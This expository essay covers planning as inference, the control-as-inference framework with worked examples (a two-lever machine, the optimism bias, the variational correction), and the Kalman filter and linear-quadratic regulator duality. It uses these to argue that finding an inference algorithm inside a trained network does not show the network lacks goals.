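# Planning as inference, and what finding an inference algorithm in a network says about its goals

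## Inference, planning, and the claim that finding one rules out the other

Probabilistic inference means working out the probabilities of unknown things from the values of known things and a model of how they are all related. Software that turns test results into the probability of a disease does inference. Planning means choosing actions by working out their consequences and comparing these against a goal, as a chess program does when it looks ahead. Inference and planning overlap a great deal mathematically. A planner can treat the desired outcome in a probabilistic model as though it had already happened, then compute which actions probably led to it. The result is a rule for acting. Researchers call this planning as inference, or control as inference. *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2025), a survey of how machines learn to act, has a section on the approach.

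The overlap between planning and inference matters for interpreting trained neural networks. A network's behaviour comes from numerical weights set by training, and nobody writes down the procedure they carry out. Some researchers therefore reverse-engineer trained networks, and they occasionally recognise a textbook inference algorithm inside one. That finding does not by itself show that the network only predicts and has no goals, because inference algorithms can also be used to plan. Explaining why takes some probability, some decision theory and one distinction from the study of causes.

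### Models, posteriors and messages

A probabilistic model assigns a probability to every joint setting of some variables. Take the weather in one town on three successive days, $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$, each either wet or dry. Suppose the first day is wet with probability 0.3, and each later day repeats the weather of the day before with probability 0.8. The model is then a product of three small tables:

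$$p(x_1,x_2,x_3)=p(x_1)\,p(x_2\mid x_1)\,p(x_3\mid x_2)$$

A factor graph is a drawing of such a product. It has a node for each variable, a node for each table (a "factor"), and a line from each table to the variables that appear in it. The weather model's factor graph is a chain.

Now a rain gauge shows that the third day was wet. Fixing $x_3$ to "wet" before computing anything else is called clamping, and the resulting distribution over the other days is the posterior. Listing every combination of wet and dry days would give the posterior, but a chain of a hundred days has more combinations than any computer could list. Sum-product message passing, also called belief propagation, avoids the list by having each part of the graph send its neighbour a short table summarising everything on its side.

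The second day receives two such tables. The forward message, computed from the first day's probabilities, gives wet a weight of $0.3\times0.8+0.7\times0.2=0.38$ and dry 0.62. The backward message gives the probability of the rain on the third day, which is 0.8 if the second day was wet and 0.2 if it was dry. Multiplying the two messages entry by entry gives 0.304 and 0.124, and rescaling these to sum to one gives a 71% probability that the second day was wet. Passing the backward message through the table joining the first two days gives 0.68 for wet and 0.32 for dry. Multiplying these by the starting probabilities and rescaling raises the probability of a wet first day from 30% to about 48%.

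*A Probabilistic Generative Model for Spectral Speech Enhancement* (2026) gives the recipe for any factor graph without loops: the posterior at each link is the forward message times the backward message, divided by the total. *An Introduction to Conditional Random Fields* (2010) draws the messages on a three-node chain and shows that belief propagation there reduces to the forward-backward algorithm. In this area one computation often has several names, so "recognising" an algorithm is less exact than it sounds. People often run the same updates on graphs with loops, but the answers are then approximate and the messages may never converge.

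This arithmetic does not depend on why $x_3$ has the value "wet". The backward message is 0.8 and 0.2 whether a gauge recorded rain, someone supposed rain for the sake of argument, or a farmer wants rain. This is harmless in the weather model because nobody can choose the value of any of its variables.

### States, actions and rewards

The standard model in which something can choose is the Markov decision process. It has states $s$, actions $a$, transition probabilities $p(s'\mid s,a)$ giving the chance of each next state, and a reward $R(s,a)$, a number measuring how good it is to take that action in that state. In the small example that Murphy reproduces, with three states and two actions, one transition has probability 0.7 and pays 5, so it adds 3.5 to the expected reward of the action that can trigger it. A policy $\pi(a\mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Together,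 the policy and the transition probabilities fix how likely any whole history $\tau$ of states and actions is:

$$p(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

The usual aim is to find the policy with the highest expected sum of rewards. When the tables are small and known, dynamic programming finds it. If the number of steps is fixed, the algorithm starts at the last step and works backwards.

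Like the weather model, that formula is a product of tables arranged in time order, and one can draw it as a factor graph and pass messages along it. Unlike the weather model, it also has action variables, whose real values are set by the system's own output, and rewards, which need some translation before message passing can use them.

Agents also use inference to estimate their current state. A robot in fog cannot see where it is, so it has to keep a posterior over its possible locations and use that to choose its actions. Murphy calls this posterior the belief state and notes that, when the model is known, it contains all the information from past observations that the best policy needs. Someone who found the part of the robot that updates the belief state would have correctly identified an inference algorithm that is also a component of a planner.

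### Learning a value and setting it

Conditioning on a variable means learning its value and revising every related belief. An intervention, written $do(x)$, sets the variable from outside, which changes beliefs about its effects but not its causes. In Woodward's (2007) barometer example, atmospheric pressure causes both the barometer's reading and storms, but the reading does not affect the weather.

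Suppose pressure is low on 20% of days, the barometer tracks it perfectly, and storms come on 60% of low-pressure days and 5% of other days. Storms then occur on 16% of days overall. Someone who sees a low reading should put the chance of a storm at 60%, but someone who pushes the needle down with a finger should leave it at 16%. On the factor graph, pushing the needle corresponds to removing the table that ties it to the pressure and then clamping it.

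People handle this distinction fairly well. In *Seeing Versus Doing*, Waldmann and Hagmayer (2005) ran four experiments in which participants learned about a causal system only by watching it. The participants then made different predictions depending on whether they believed someone had merely observed an event or had caused it.

Using inference mechanically for planning can easily produce bad plans. Suppose someone wants fair weather, clamps "no storm", and computes the posterior for the barometer needle. The probability of a high reading rises from 80% to about 90%. If the needle is treated as an action variable, this seems to recommend pushing it up, which would do nothing for the weather. So a posterior over an action variable is a sensible plan only if the model treats the action as something the system sets. A machine that pushed barometer needles up to bring sunshine would be planning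 badly, but it would still be acting for the sake of an outcome.

### The argument from a recognised algorithm

The inference from "this network runs a known algorithm" to "this network has no goals" is usually quick and informal. Written out, it goes:

1. Researchers reverse-engineer a trained network and establish what it computes.
2. The computation matches a known inference algorithm.
3. An inference algorithm only computes what is probable.
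4. Therefore the network has no goals.

The first two steps can be true of real networks. In *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, Agarwal (2025) trained small transformers (the architecture behind most language models) on tasks where a formula gives the true posterior and memorising the answers is impossible. The networks reproduced the posterior with an error of between a ten-thousandth and a thousandth of a bit. Simpler networks of matched capacity had errors orders of magnitude larger. Agarwal also linked the geometry of the transformers' internal representations to steps such as accumulating evidence. Other studies go further in recovering the algorithm itself.

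The argument is appealing because the alternative is to search a network for a goal and find nothing, which proves little. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) makes this point formally for interpretability probes, tools that read a model's internal representations. If a probe gives different readings for two situations, the model's representations of them differ, but if the readings are the same, the representations may still differ unless the probe preserves all the information in them.

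*Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) describes an experiment in which such a search failed. Up to 1,000 small linear networks were each trained on one of two tasks, and classifiers were then trained to tell from the raw weights which task a network had learned. The classifiers could not do it. The paper's explanation is that too many different sets of weights can serve the same goal, which may be right. The result also shows that classifiers can miss a real difference in what networks compute, since the two tasks were different and easy enough to guarantee that training succeeded.

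Positive identification seems to avoid these problems, because if researchers know the entire procedure, there is no unexamined part that could contain a goal. I think that is a fair point, though a limited one.

Finding an inference algorithm in a network rules out goals only if the algorithm accounts for the whole network and a system with goals could not be running it.

A theorem about transformers shows why that last condition matters. In *Transformers are Bayesian Networks*, Coppola (2026) proved that every transformer with sigmoid feed-forward layers carries out a weighted form of loopy belief propagation, one round per layer, on a factor graph defined by its weights. The proof, which the Lean proof checker verified, holds for trained, random and hand-built weights, so it covers a sigmoid transformer trained by reward to win at chess. If matching belief propagation were enough to rule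 out goals, we could conclude without examining any network that no sigmoid transformer could have goals, however it was trained.

A defender can reply that only an exact match should count. In support, Coppola shows that a sigmoid transformer that computes exact posteriors for all inputs must combine its incoming messages with equal weights and no added bias. This restricts how the network combines evidence, but leaves open what the variables stand for, what the tables contain and who clamps the variables.

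The argument therefore depends on the premise that an inference algorithm only computes what is probable. This is true of the algorithm itself, since sum-product only turns tables and clamped values into probabilities. But the whole system can still be planning, because a probability distribution over its own actions, conditioned on the desired outcome, is a policy.

### Agency as a matter of degree

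To say whether a system has goals, we need an account of what having goals involves. In *Superintelligent Agents pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) base their account of agency on affordances, goal-directedness and intelligence. They developed it for the Scientist AI, a proposed predictor meant to have intelligence but not the other two. A later overview by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, *The Scientist AI*, treats each of the three as a matter of degree and calls a system agentic to the extent that it scores high on all of them.

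Affordances are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. Intelligence covers learning, memory and reasoning from knowledge. Goal-directedness is the hardest of the three to define. Fornasiere and colleagues define it as preferring one outcome in the environment to another, all else being equal. A chess engine is goal-directed because it prefers winning to losing. A classifier trained in the standard way to assign accurate probabilities has no such preference, but one that artificially puts double weight on one class does.

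In the classifier example, doubling an entry in the table does not change the inference algorithm, so researchers who reverse-engineered both versions would find the same procedure in each. The doubled entry could reflect a preference for an outcome, but it could also be a correction if the class was half as common in the training data as in the real world. Researchers would need to know where the number came from to tell which.

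Three questions therefore apply to any system in which someone has found an inference algorithm.

**Which variables are clamped, and why to those values?** A variable clamped to rain on the third day might represent an observation, a supposition or a wish. The question also applies to tables that give extra weight to some outcomes, since these can encode a preference without clamping.

Which variables does the system's output set? A posterior over a motor command sets the motor's movement if the motor executes the command, but a posterior over yesterday's weather doesn't set any variable.

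Suppose a model computes a 71% chance of rain. A newspaper can print that number, or a program can respond to it by opening a sluice gate and then query the model again about the effect. A program that chooses a model's queries and uses its answers is called a scaffold. It can turn a series of forecasts into a plan without changing the model's computation.

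## Conditioning a Markov chain on success

Sum-product message passing can produce a plan if the model contains action variables and a definition of success. Attias gave an early version in *Planning by Probabilistic Inference* (2003). He treated actions as hidden variables with prior probabilities, assumed that the system had reached its goal state within a set number of steps, and computed the posterior over the actions, which served as the plan.

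A goal is either reached or not, but rewards in a Markov decision process can be any size. Most later work therefore converts rewards into probabilities first. *Reinforcement Learning and Control as Probabilistic Inference* (Levine, 2018) gives the standard derivation, and a machine with two levers is enough to illustrate it.

One lever is safe and always produces a middling result (reward −2). The other is a gamble that produces a good result (reward 0) one time in five and a bad result (reward −3) the rest of the time. The gamble's average reward is $0.2\times0+0.8\times(-3)=-2.4$, so anyone who wants the highest expected reward should pull the safe lever.

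### A success variable for each step

Levine adds a yes-or-no variable $O_t$, the optimality variable, to every time step. Its probability of being 1 depends on the reward at that step:

$$p(O_t=1\mid s_t,a_t)=\exp(R(s_t,a_t))$$

Success is certain with a reward of 0, has a probability of 0.135 with a reward of −2, and 0.050 with a reward of −3. $O_t$ can be thought of as a biased coin that lands on 1 more often when the reward is higher. The name "optimality" is a little misleading, because the variable does not record whether the action was the best one available. Pulling the sure lever is the best choice here, but it "succeeds" only 13.5% of the time.

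The exponential is used because it turns a sum of rewards over time into a product of probabilities. If a history has rewards of −2 and −3, the chance that both steps succeed is $0.135\times0.050$, which is the exponential of −5. Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, acknowledges that the exponential is a modelling assumption, chosen to make the answer match a known form of reinforcement learning.

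A probability cannot exceed 1, so the rewards have to be zero or negative. If the three results were worth 3, 1 and 0 points, subtracting 3 from each would give the rewards in the example. *What Information Buys in Active Inference* (2026) subtracts a constant in this way, which shifts all the values at a step equally and so doesn't change the comparison between actions. *Not all uncertainty is alike* (2026) points out that "probabilities" above 1 do no harm to the inference, although its own model avoids them with an S-shaped function that stays between 0 and 1.

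Now clamp every optimality variable to 1. By Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a whole history $\tau$ is proportional to its prior probability times the exponential of its total reward:

$$p(\tau\mid O=1)\;\propto\;p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}p(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)\,\exp(R(s_t,a_t))$$

This is the formula for a history from the Markov decision process, with one extra table per step. The term $p(a_t\mid s_t)$ is now a prior over actions, usually uniform, and does not encode which actions are good.

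### Messages from the last step to the first

The backward message $\beta_t(s,a)$ is the probability that every step from $t$ onwards succeeds, given that the system is in state $s$ and takes action $a$. Averaging over the prior on actions gives the corresponding message for a state:

$$\beta_t(s)=\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)$$

After the last step there is nothing left to succeed at, so $\beta_T(s)=1$. Each earlier message follows from the one after it:

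$$\beta_t(s,a)=\exp(R(s,a))\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,\beta_{t+1}(s')$$

In the lever machine, let the result be the second state and let the reward arrive there. The message coming back from the second state is then a table over the three results: 1 for good, 0.135 for middling and 0.050 for bad. Pulling a lever costs nothing in itself, so each lever's message is the average of this table over the results that the lever can produce:

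$$\beta(\text{sure})=0.135,\qquad \beta(\text{gamble})=0.2\times1+0.8\times0.050=0.240$$

The last step is to read off the actions. Bayes' rule gives

$$p(a\mid s,\,O=1)=\frac{p(a\mid s)\,\beta_t(s,a)}{\beta_t(s)}$$

Successes before time $t$ drop out because the current state contains everything about the past that affects the future. With equal priors on the levers, the gamble's posterior probability is $0.240/(0.240+0.135)$, or 0.64.

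This formula is a policy, and the steps that produced it were the same as in the weather model.

Taking logarithms shows how close this is to ordinary planning. Write $Q$ for the log of the state-action message and $V$ for the log of the state message. The two recursions become

$$Q_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\ln\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V_{t+1}(s')}$$

$$V_t(s)=\ln\sum_a p(a\mid s)\,e^{Q_t(s,a)}$$

In the Bellman equation, the basic equation of dynamic programming, the value of an action is its reward plus the average value of the next state, and the value of a state is the value of its best action. The second recursion above replaces this maximum over actions with a soft version. If two equally likely actions have $Q$ values of −10 and −20, the formula gives −10.69, which is the larger value minus a constant of 0.69 (log 2) that comes from the equal prior probabilities. When the values are close together,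 both actions contribute to the result.

If each action leads to exactly one next state, the first recursion simplifies to $Q=R+V$, which matches the Bellman equation, so the soft maximum is the only remaining difference. Levine shows that the policy then maximises expected reward plus entropy, a measure of how evenly the policy spreads its choices. Researchers call this maximum entropy reinforcement learning.

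Several people worked out parts of this derivation independently. Todorov's *Linearly-Solvable Markov Decision Problems* (2006) showed that for one class of problems, an exponential transformation removes the maximum from the Bellman equation and makes it linear. The message recursion is also linear, since it consists only of sums and products. In his work on maximum causal entropy (2010), Ziebart derived the soft equations in a different way, using a formulation that, as Levine notes, has no optimality variables.

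Toussaint and Storkey (2006), in *Probabilistic Inference for Solving Discrete and Continuous State Markov Decision Processes*, had already connected backward messages to values, but without the exponential. They objected that Attias had to fix the plan's length in advance and that his most probable action sequence need not maximise expected reward. In their model, a binary reward variable equals 1 with probability proportional to the reward itself. They proved that the likelihood of observing a 1 is then proportional to the expected discounted return, the usual target of reinforcement learning.

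Their algorithm alternates between computing posteriors under the current policy, given a reward of 1, and updating the policy. With exact inference and a greedy update, this is effectively policy iteration, a standard method of dynamic programming. Toussaint and Storkey tried it on a maze of 100 by 100 squares where one move in five went somewhere random. In the parts of the maze that the planner was likely to visit, its policy was identical to those from value iteration and policy iteration. Likelihood maximisation and policy iteration are both correct descriptions of the same code.

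### Optimism about luck

The lever calculation has a problem. It favours the gamble, 0.64 to 0.36, even though the gamble has the lower average reward.

The fault is that conditioning on success raises the probability that the gamble comes off from 0.2 to $0.2/0.240$, or 0.83. It changes beliefs about the machine as well as the levers, because a good result is one possible explanation for success. *Variational Inverse Control with Events* (2018) describes the next-state distribution as seeming to "conspire" to make good outcomes likelier. *What Type of Inference is Active Inference?* (2026) calls the problem optimistic inference.

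The first of the two log recursions shows this effect. The Bellman equation takes a plain average of the values of the next states, but this recursion exponentiates the values, averages them and takes the log, so a single very good outcome can dominate. It gives the gamble a value of $\ln 0.240=-1.43$ rather than its true average of −2.4. *Risk-sensitive control as inference with Rényi divergence* (2024) notes that the recursion resembles the Bellman equation of a risk-seeking controller but is not quite the same as the conventional one.

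Levine's explanation is that exact conditioning assumes the agent can partly control the world's randomness as well as its own actions, and incurs a penalty for using that control. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution departs from another. On the lever machine, raising the probability of a good result from 0.2 to 0.83 raises the gamble's expected reward to −0.50 and incurs a penalty of 0.93, for a total of −1.43. An agent that could change the probabilities with this penalty would be right to prefer the gamble to a sure −2. A person at a real machine can't change them, and as Russo (2026) observes in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, imitating the actions from successful histories does not reproduce the luck.

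Russo proved that a policy obtained by exact conditioning on success never has a lower chance of success than the policy it started from, so conditioning is not simply a bad way to choose actions. On the lever machine, for example, pulling the levers equally often gives a success probability of 0.188, and pulling them in the conditioned proportions raises it to 0.202. However, the expected reward falls from −2.20 to −2.26.

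So the inference has raised the chance of success, which is different from raising expected reward. When that chance is defined as exponential in reward, one excellent result adds more to it than several poor ones take away.

Making the success probability linear in reward removes the conflict. Toussaint and Storkey's model would require rescaling the three results to 1, one third and 0. The gamble then succeeds 20% of the time and the sure lever 33%, so conditioning on success lowers the probability of choosing the gamble from 0.5 to 0.375. Using each posterior as the next prior lowers it further, to 0.26 and then 0.18. Under the exponential definition, the same repeated conditioning raises it from 0.64 to 0.76 and then 0.85.

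Even with the linear definition, conditioning on success assigns probability 1 to any gamble having succeeded. This doesn't distort the choice of lever here, because the levers are still compared by their true average rewards. Russo finds that the choice is distorted when success means exceeding a high threshold. In his example with a hundred options, raising the threshold helps at first but eventually selects options with poor averages and volatile results.

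A drawback of a linear definition is that a single round of conditioning may barely change the policy. Russo gives the example of two options that succeed with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505. If the policy starts by choosing each option half the time, conditioning on success makes it choose them with probabilities 0.495 and 0.505, which closes only 1% of the gap to always choosing the better one.

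### Holding the odds fixed

Levine keeps the exponential and repairs the inference. The repair is a form of variational inference, which replaces an exact posterior with the closest member of a restricted family of distributions. Here the family contains only histories in which the world behaves according to its true probabilities:

$$q(\tau)=p(s_0)\prod_{t=0}^{T-1}\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\,p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$$

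Only the policy $\pi$ can vary. When one measures the divergence between $q$ and the exact posterior, the transition probabilities appear in both and cancel. With a uniform prior on actions, minimising what is left amounts to maximising

$$\mathbb{E}_q\left[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big(R(s_t,a_t)-\ln\pi(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\right]$$

The first term is expected reward and the second is entropy. Solving backwards from the last step gives the same soft maximum over actions as before, but the value of an action is now

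$$Q_t(s,a)=R(s,a)+\sum_{s'}p(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s')$$

This is the plain average from the Bellman equation. The gamble's value returns to −2.4, so its weight becomes $e^{-2.4}=0.091$, compared with 0.135 for the sure lever, and its probability falls from 0.64 to 0.40.

Because of the entropy term, the policy still pulls the worse lever two times in five, which lowers its expected reward by 0.16 compared with always playing safe. Multiplying all the rewards by a large number makes entropy matter less, and Levine notes that in the limit this recovers standard optimal control. With rewards ten times as large, the corrected policy gambles less than 2% of the time. The uncorrected planner, which uses exact conditioning, instead becomes more likely to gamble, and does so on all but about one occasion in a hundred million.

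*MDP Planning as Policy Inference* (2026) avoids the problem by treating the whole policy as the unknown variable and weighting each policy by the exponential of its expected return. If the candidates are "always gamble" and "always play safe", this also gives the gamble 0.40, because it averages over luck before taking the exponential. Another variation replaces the sum over actions with a maximum, which leads to a planner with its own message-passing rules.

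### A goal and an alarm

Now suppose nobody wants anything from the machine. An operator pulls each lever half the time, and an alarm sounds after every good result, 13.5% of middling results and 5.0% of bad ones. An engineer in the next room hears the alarm and wonders which lever the operator pulled.

The engineer clamps the alarm variable to "sounded" and passes messages backwards. All the numbers are the same as before. The table over results is 1, 0.135 and 0.050, the messages to the levers are 0.135 and 0.240, and the posterior for the gamble is 0.64.

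| Number | If the alarm sounded | If someone wants a good result |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 0.135, 0.050 | Chance of the alarm after each result | Exponential of each result's reward |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | How often the operator pulls each lever | Default weights on the two actions |
| 0.64 | Chance that the operator pulled the gamble lever | How often to pull the gamble lever |
| 0.83 | Chance that the gamble came off, if the operator took it | Unjustified optimism |

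The two columns give the same answer because the calculation doesn't use the information that distinguishes them. The alarm's full table also has entries of 0, 0.865 and 0.950 for silence. Clamping the alarm to "sounded" discards these entries and leaves one non-negative number for each result. The scale of these numbers doesn't matter either. Entries of 10, 1.35 and 0.50 could not all be probabilities, but they would give the same posterior, because rescaling it to sum to one cancels the factor of ten.

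Levine makes half of this point by noting that one can delete the optimality variables and attach a factor $\exp(R)$ directly to the states and actions without changing the inference. Any likelihood can also be treated as a reward, because its logarithm is zero or negative, as the framework requires of rewards. Every observation clamped in a probabilistic model is therefore formally a reward, and hearing the alarm has the same mathematical effect as assigning rewards of 0, −2 and −3 to its possible causes.

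Drawing the causal arrows does not help either, because in both cases the lever causes the result and depends on nothing else in the model. Unlike the barometer needle, a lever affects what follows, so the action that is probable given success might also raise the chance of success.

The prior over actions is ambiguous in the same way. If the operator pulled the gamble lever only one time in ten, the engineer should lower the posterior from 0.64 to 0.16. A planner with the same prior would get the same number, but its prior might represent a habit, a penalty for pulling the lever or an arbitrary starting point. Levine points out that one can absorb any uneven prior into the reward, so a habit and a preference can look the same in the final tables.

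Researchers in this area have long used the ambiguity on purpose. Toussaint's *Probabilistic inference as a model of planned behavior* describes methods that compute a posterior over states when applied to sensor readings and a posterior over actions when used to choose what to do. Verma and Rao's *Graphical Models for Planning and Imitation in Uncertain Environments* (2005) uses one such framework for both planning and goal-based imitation. Rawat describes finding a policy from known rewards and recovering rewards from observed behaviour as two queries to a single model.

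The standard for judging the answer does differ. The engineer's 64% is correct if the operator pulled the gamble lever on 64% of the occasions when the alarm sounded. The 83% is correct in the same sense, and it isn't optimistic, because an alarm is evidence of a lucky result. When the same 0.64 sets the probability of pulling the lever, the frequency matches it automatically, so the sensible test is how much reward follows. On that test 0.64 does worse than 0.40, although 0.40 would be the wrong answer for the engineer.

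This suggests a possible clue for someone examining an unknown system. A procedure that conditions on an event but leaves the probabilities of chance outcomes unchanged would make sense in a planner but would be odd in a forecaster. The clue is weak, though. It disappears when each action has only one possible result, because the corrected and uncorrected calculations then agree. An ordinary inference could also produce 0.40 if its model assigned likelihoods of 0.091 and 0.135 directly to the levers.

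Not all planning problems can be treated this way. Kalman first showed the correspondence between control and estimation for one special class of problems. Todorov, in *General duality between optimal control and estimation*, extended it by relating exponentiated costs to probabilities. He found that control is the larger class, since only some control problems have a corresponding estimation problem. The lever machine is one that does, and its counterpart is the alarm.

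### Whether the posterior is a belief about the best action

One serious objection is that control as inference is misnamed. O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu (2020) argue in *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* that its "posterior" is generally not closely related to the probability that an action is optimal. In the lever machine, for example, the odds and rewards are all known, so the probability that the gamble has the higher expected reward is zero, and neither 0.64 nor 0.40 is an estimate of that probability.

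The gap matters most when an agent has to learn how its world works. O'Donoghue and colleagues describe a choice among $N$ actions in which the first gives a reward of 1, the second gives either 2 or −2, and the others all give slightly less than 1. The agent doesn't know the second action's reward, but trying it once would reveal it. If there are more than a few rounds, the best worst-case strategy is to try the second action immediately, which loses at most 3 in reward compared with taking the first.

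If the two possibilities are equally likely, the second action has a 50% chance of being the best. The control-as-inference recipe uses only the action's average payoff, which is 0, so it gives the action a weight of $e^0$, against roughly $e^1$ for each other action. With a hundred actions, the agent tries the second one less than 0.4% of the time, and it can go hundreds of rounds without learning which possibility is true, even though a single try would show it.

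Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, give an example in which the failure gets worse as the task gets longer. An agent starts at one end of a chain of $L$ states, and the far end gives a reward of either 1 or −1 with equal probability. Each step along the chain carries a tiny penalty, and the agent can leave at any point without penalty. Algorithms based on exponentiated reward leave or continue with equal probability at every state, so the expected number of attempts before they reach the end grows as $2^L$, which means hundreds of thousands of attempts for a chain of twenty states.

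Tarbouriech and colleagues trace this to the optimality variables, and say the usual framework does not perform valid inference on them. They replace the exponential with the explicit event that the system reaches this state by optimal actions and the action taken there is also optimal. The posterior probability of this event gives a policy that needs two attempts on the chain on average. The condition on earlier actions is essential because an agent that considers only whether its present action is optimal again leaves half the time at each state, even though taking a few steps and then leaving could never be the best plan.

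The exact posterior takes too much computation in most cases, so O'Donoghue and colleagues approximate it. They also found that a small modification to the original framework gives algorithms that provably perform well, and they acknowledge that the unmodified versions do well where exploration is not the main difficulty.

The objection to the word "posterior" is right, at least if the word is supposed to mean the agent's belief about which action is best. The calculation applies Bayes' rule correctly, but to an event that nobody observed. *MDP Planning as Policy Inference* calls such events fictitious observations, and Rawat describes the framework as probabilistic inference in the computational sense, not the statistical one.

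The critics' objection is that the framework plans badly under uncertainty, but a bad planner still selects actions for their results, so the objection doesn't support the argument that inference algorithms have no goals. The critics' alternatives also combine inference and planning more tightly. Thompson sampling, a method from 1933 that both papers discuss, chooses each policy with the probability that it is the best one given the data so far. That probability is a genuine belief about the world, obtained by valid statistical inference, and the agent acts on it directly.

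## The Kalman filter and the linear-quadratic regulator

In 1960 Rudolf Kalman showed that two standard problems in control engineering have the same solution. One is estimating a quantity from noisy readings, and the other is steering a quantity towards a target with the lowest total penalty. Every variable in these problems is a continuous number, such as a boat's distance from its course, whereas the lever machine had three possible results.

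Suppose waves push the boat sideways by a random amount each minute, and a satellite receiver reports the boat's distance from the course with a random error. The Kalman filter keeps a best estimate of the distance and a variance that measures how uncertain the estimate is. Each minute it predicts the distance, then moves the estimate a fraction of the way from the prediction towards the new reading. Engineers call this fraction the gain.

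The linear-quadratic regulator computes how hard a boat's thruster should push each minute to keep the boat on course. Each minute off course carries a penalty proportional to the square of the distance, and each push carries a penalty proportional to the square of its size. The regulator finds the pushes with the lowest total penalty. At each minute the best push is a fraction of the current distance, and engineers call this fraction the gain too.

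### The same equation twice

Let $x_t$ be the distance at minute $t$. In the filter's model, the next distance is $a x_t$ plus a disturbance with variance $n_x$, and the reading is $h x_t$ plus an error with variance $n_y$. If $P_t$ is the variance of the prediction for minute $t$, the gain and the next variance are

$$K_t=\frac{a\,h\,P_t}{h^2P_t+n_y},\qquad P_{t+1}=n_x+\frac{a^2\,n_y\,P_t}{h^2P_t+n_y}$$

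In the regulator's model, the next distance is $a x_t+b u_t$, where $u_t$ is the push, and each minute costs $c_x x_t^2+c_u u_t^2$. The lowest possible cost from minute $t$ onwards is $J_t x_t^2$, with

$$L_t=\frac{a\,b\,J_{t+1}}{b^2J_{t+1}+c_u},\qquad J_t=c_x+\frac{a^2\,c_u\,J_{t+1}}{b^2J_{t+1}+c_u}$$

The right-hand formula in each pair is a Riccati equation. In the filter, the waves add $n_x$ to the uncertainty that remains after the reading. In the regulator, the current cost of being off course adds $c_x$ to the later cost that remains after the best push.

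Replacing the noise variances $n_x$ and $n_y$ with the costs $c_x$ and $c_u$, and $h$ with $b$, turns the filter's equations into the regulator's, except for the direction of time. The filter starts with the uncertainty at departure and computes each variance from the previous one, while the regulator starts at the end of the trip and computes each cost from the one after it.

With every coefficient set to 1, both equations give the next value as $1+\text{value}/(\text{value}+1)$. The filter starts from 1 if the first prediction has a variance of 1. The regulator starts from 1 because a push in the last minute would come too late to help, which leaves only the cost of being off course.

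| | Start | After 1 step | After 2 | After 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variance $P$ or cost $J$ | 1 | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.615 | 1.618 |
| Gain computed from it | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.615 | 0.618 | 0.618 |

The regulator's values converge to the golden ratio. In *A Simple Optimal Control Sequence in Terms of Fibonacci Numbers*, McCausland wrote these values as 1/1, 3/2, 8/5 and 21/13, which are ratios of neighbouring Fibonacci numbers. In *Using Generalized Fibonacci Sequences for Solving the One-Dimensional LQR Problem*, Byström, Lystad and Nyman (2010) extended this to other coefficients and reported that Benavoli and colleagues found the golden ratio in the Kalman filter for a drifting quantity with equal noise variances.

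McCausland also solved the case in which the state must finish at exactly zero. The values are then 2, 1.667 and 1.625, approaching the limit from above. A filter produces the same sequence if it starts with no information about the boat's position, so a complete lack of initial information corresponds to an absolute requirement on the final state.

### Beliefs and motors

The Riccati equation uses neither the readings nor the boat's position, so engineers can compute all the gains before the trip begins. The filter and the regulator multiply their gains by different quantities.

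The filter multiplies a prediction error by its gain, whereas the regulator multiplies the state itself. If the filter predicted that the boat would be on course and the receiver reports that it is 2 metres off, a gain of 0.618 moves the estimate to 1.24 metres. If the boat is 2 metres off course, a regulator with the same gain commands the thruster to push it back by 1.24 metres.

The match extends beyond the first step. Once the gain has settled, the regulator pushes a boat that is 1 metre off course by 0.618, 0.236 and 0.090 metres in successive minutes. The filter's estimate is a weighted average of past readings, and the same numbers are its weights going back in time, with 0.618 on the latest reading, 0.236 on the one before and 0.090 on the one before that.

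A real autopilot would normally use both the filter and the regulator. The filter would turn a reading of 2 metres into an estimate of 1.24 metres, and the regulator would respond with a push of 0.76 metres. For linear systems with quadratic costs and bell-curve noise, engineers can design the two separately and the combination is still optimal.

### Several variables at once

A more realistic model of the boat would include its speed as well as its position. The state is then a list of numbers, and the coefficients become matrices. In lecture slides, Todorov (2014) sets out the two recursions side by side. With capital letters for the matrix versions of the same quantities, the filter is

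$$K_t=AP_tH^\top(N_y+HP_tH^\top)^{-1},\qquad P_{t+1}=N_x+(A-K_tH)P_tA^\top$$

and the regulator is

$$L_t=(C_u+B^\top J_{t+1}B)^{-1}B^\top J_{t+1}A,\qquad J_t=C_x+A^\top J_{t+1}(A-BL_t)$$

The symbol $\top$ marks a transpose, a matrix with its rows and columns exchanged. The following dictionary converts either recursion into the other.

| Filter | Regulator |
|---|---|
| Variance of the prediction, $P$ | Cost coefficient, $J$ |
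| Dynamics, $A$ | Transposed dynamics, $A^\top$ |
| What the sensors read, $H$ | What the motors move, transposed, $B^\top$ |
| Variance of the disturbances, $N_x$ | Cost of being off target, $C_x$ |
| Variance of the reading errors, $N_y$ | Cost of pushing, $C_u$ |
| Gain, $K$ | Transposed gain, $L^\top$ |
| Time runs forward | Time runs backward |

*Arrow of Time in Estimation and Control* (Kim and Mehta, 2024) quotes Kalman's original recipe, which is to transpose the dynamics, exchange inputs and outputs, and reverse time. Kalman and Bucy (1961) worked out the continuous-time version in *New Results in Linear Filtering and Prediction Theory* and noted that disturbances with a nonzero average in the estimation problem correspond to a nonzero target in the control problem.

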